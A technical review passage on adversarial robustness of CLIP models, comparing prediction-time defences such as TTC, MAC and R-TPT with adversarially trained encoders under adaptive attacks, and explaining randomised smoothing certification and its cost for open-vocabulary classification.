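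Researchers who propose these defences give a practical reason for testing them against an attacker who doesn't know about them. Sheng and colleagues argue that real attackers have the public CLIP model but don't know what the user has added to it. Malik and colleagues argue similarly and point out that TTC, MAC, AOM, Defend-CLIP and R-TPT all use this setting. These tests show how well a defence handles perturbations made for plain CLIP, which may be the most common kind. I don't think they justify calling a defence robust in general, because an attacker can read the published method and try it.

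Defenders have run few adaptive tests of their own. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about TTC may be able to break it, and they outline such an attack, but they don't report TTC's accuracy under it. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* reports that MAC keeps 17.5% accuracy under an adaptive attack, and presents this as evidence of resilience because TTC scored 2.4%. But 17.5% is more than 60% lower than MAC's accuracy under ordinary PGD. R-TPT scored 36.2% in the same comparison, but the attack was built for MAC, so the result doesn't show how R-TPT would fare against an attack built for R-TPT.

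Something very similar had already happened with earlier image classifiers. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, retested nine defences that run an iterative procedure for each test image. Their attackers knew the defence in full. These are four of the results, for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Defence | Reported | Retested | Same classifier without the defence | Prediction time |
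|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8 times as long |
| Hedge Defense | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46 times |
| Purification with a generative model | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176 times |
| Purification with a self-supervised task | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518 times |

All nine papers had overestimated robustness, and none of the defences improved significantly on ordinary adversarially trained classifiers. Four defences made an already robust classifier easier to fool, including Hedge Defense, which Xing and colleagues call the closest relative of TTC. The defence in the third row is a partial exception because it gave a completely vulnerable classifier some real protection. But 33.7% was far below what adversarial training achieved at the time, and each prediction took 176 times as long.

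### Replacement or addition?

Comparisons with adversarially trained encoders are often uneven. In the table of 12 datasets, the figures for TeCoA and FARE closely match earlier results from attacks on those encoders' own weights, while the attacks on the prediction-time defences did not account for the defence. The two encoders also seem to have been trained only at a budget of 1/255, which partly explains their low accuracy at larger budgets.

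Sheng and colleagues provide a more even comparison, using ViT-B/32 at 4/255. They appear to have computed the attacks on the original CLIP for every method, so neither kind of defence faced an attack aimed at it. Leaving out FGVCAircraft again, FARE averaged 44.7% under attack and R-TPT 39.1%. On clean images, R-TPT averaged 62.5% and FARE 46.9%. Prediction-time defence therefore has a clear advantage in clean accuracy, but not always in robustness, even when the attacker is unaware of it.

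The measured robustness of adversarially trained encoders also depends heavily on which model the attack targets. On Caltech101, a TeCoA encoder scored 78.0% in this comparison but 44.3% when Sheng and colleagues computed the attack on its own weights. The second test gives the attacker full knowledge of the defence, because an adversarially trained encoder has no hidden step at prediction time. Researchers rarely test prediction-time defences against an attacker with full knowledge of them.

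Users can also combine the two approaches. With the attack computed on TeCoA's weights, adding R-TPT raised average accuracy on the seven datasets from 14.0% to 23.9%, though clean accuracy fell. In tests at 1/255, TTC raised FARE's average from 20.0% to 33.9% but TeCoA's only from 26.5% to 29.1%. Xing and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to TTC's reliance on the encoder's sensitivity to pixel changes, which adversarial training reduces. The attacker again knew the encoder but not the added defence. Given the 2022 retests, there is good reason to check whether such gains hold when the attacker knows both.

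### Randomised smoothing gives a proof

Randomised smoothing also works at prediction time, but it provides a guarantee that covers every attacker, including one who knows how the defence works. It adds Gaussian noise of strength σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent class. Averaging the copies' vectors, as AOM and ReACT-CLIP do, gives no such guarantee.

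Let p be the probability that a noisy copy receives the top class. If an attacker moves the image by a Euclidean distance d, the noisy copies come from a shifted distribution that overlaps with the old one. However the classifier behaves, this overlap means that the top class keeps a probability of at least

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. While this is above one half, no other class can overtake the top one. The prediction is therefore certain to stay the same for any perturbation shorter than the certified radius:

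$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. A perturbation half as long leaves the top class with a probability of at least 74%. The user has to estimate p from a sample, so the method uses a deliberately low estimate, and the certificate still has a small, known chance of being wrong.

A radius of 0.32 limits the total length of the perturbation, whereas a budget of 4/255 limits the change to each pixel value. Changing each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image by ε gives a perturbation of length ε times the square root of 150,528, or about 388ε. A radius of 0.32 therefore guarantees protection only up to about 0.2/255 per value, a fifth of the smallest budget in most tests on CLIP.

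More copies help only slightly. If all 10,000 noisy copies were assigned the same class, the lower estimate of p at 99.9% confidence would be 0.9993, and the radius would be 0.80, equivalent to about 0.5/255 per value. At the same noise level, a guarantee at 1/255 would require about 12 billion copies, all assigned the same class.

More noise enlarges the radius for the same p but makes the images harder to classify. CLIP's ViT-B/16 classified only 11.2% of ImageNet images correctly under the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. A model this inaccurate under noise can't have high certified accuracy.

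CLIP adds another cost, because users can change the list of classes at any time and each new list needs its own certificates. Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023) address this with Open Vocabulary Certification, introduced in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*. It treats a classifier with new descriptions as a slightly changed version of one that already has certificates. If the two disagree on at most a share ζ of the noisy copies, the new radius is at least

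$$R_{\text{new}} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p-\zeta)$$

With ζ = 0.02, the radius in the earlier example shrinks from 0.32 to 0.29. Storing the image vectors of the noisy copies also avoids running the copies through the image encoder again. Together, these steps made certification about 100 times faster for new descriptions in tests with several image-text encoders on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A further shortcut replaces the stored vectors with samples from a fitted normal distribution, but with this approximation the result is no longer a strict proof.

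*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends such guarantees to models that generate text, by sorting their answers into categories such as harmful and harmless.
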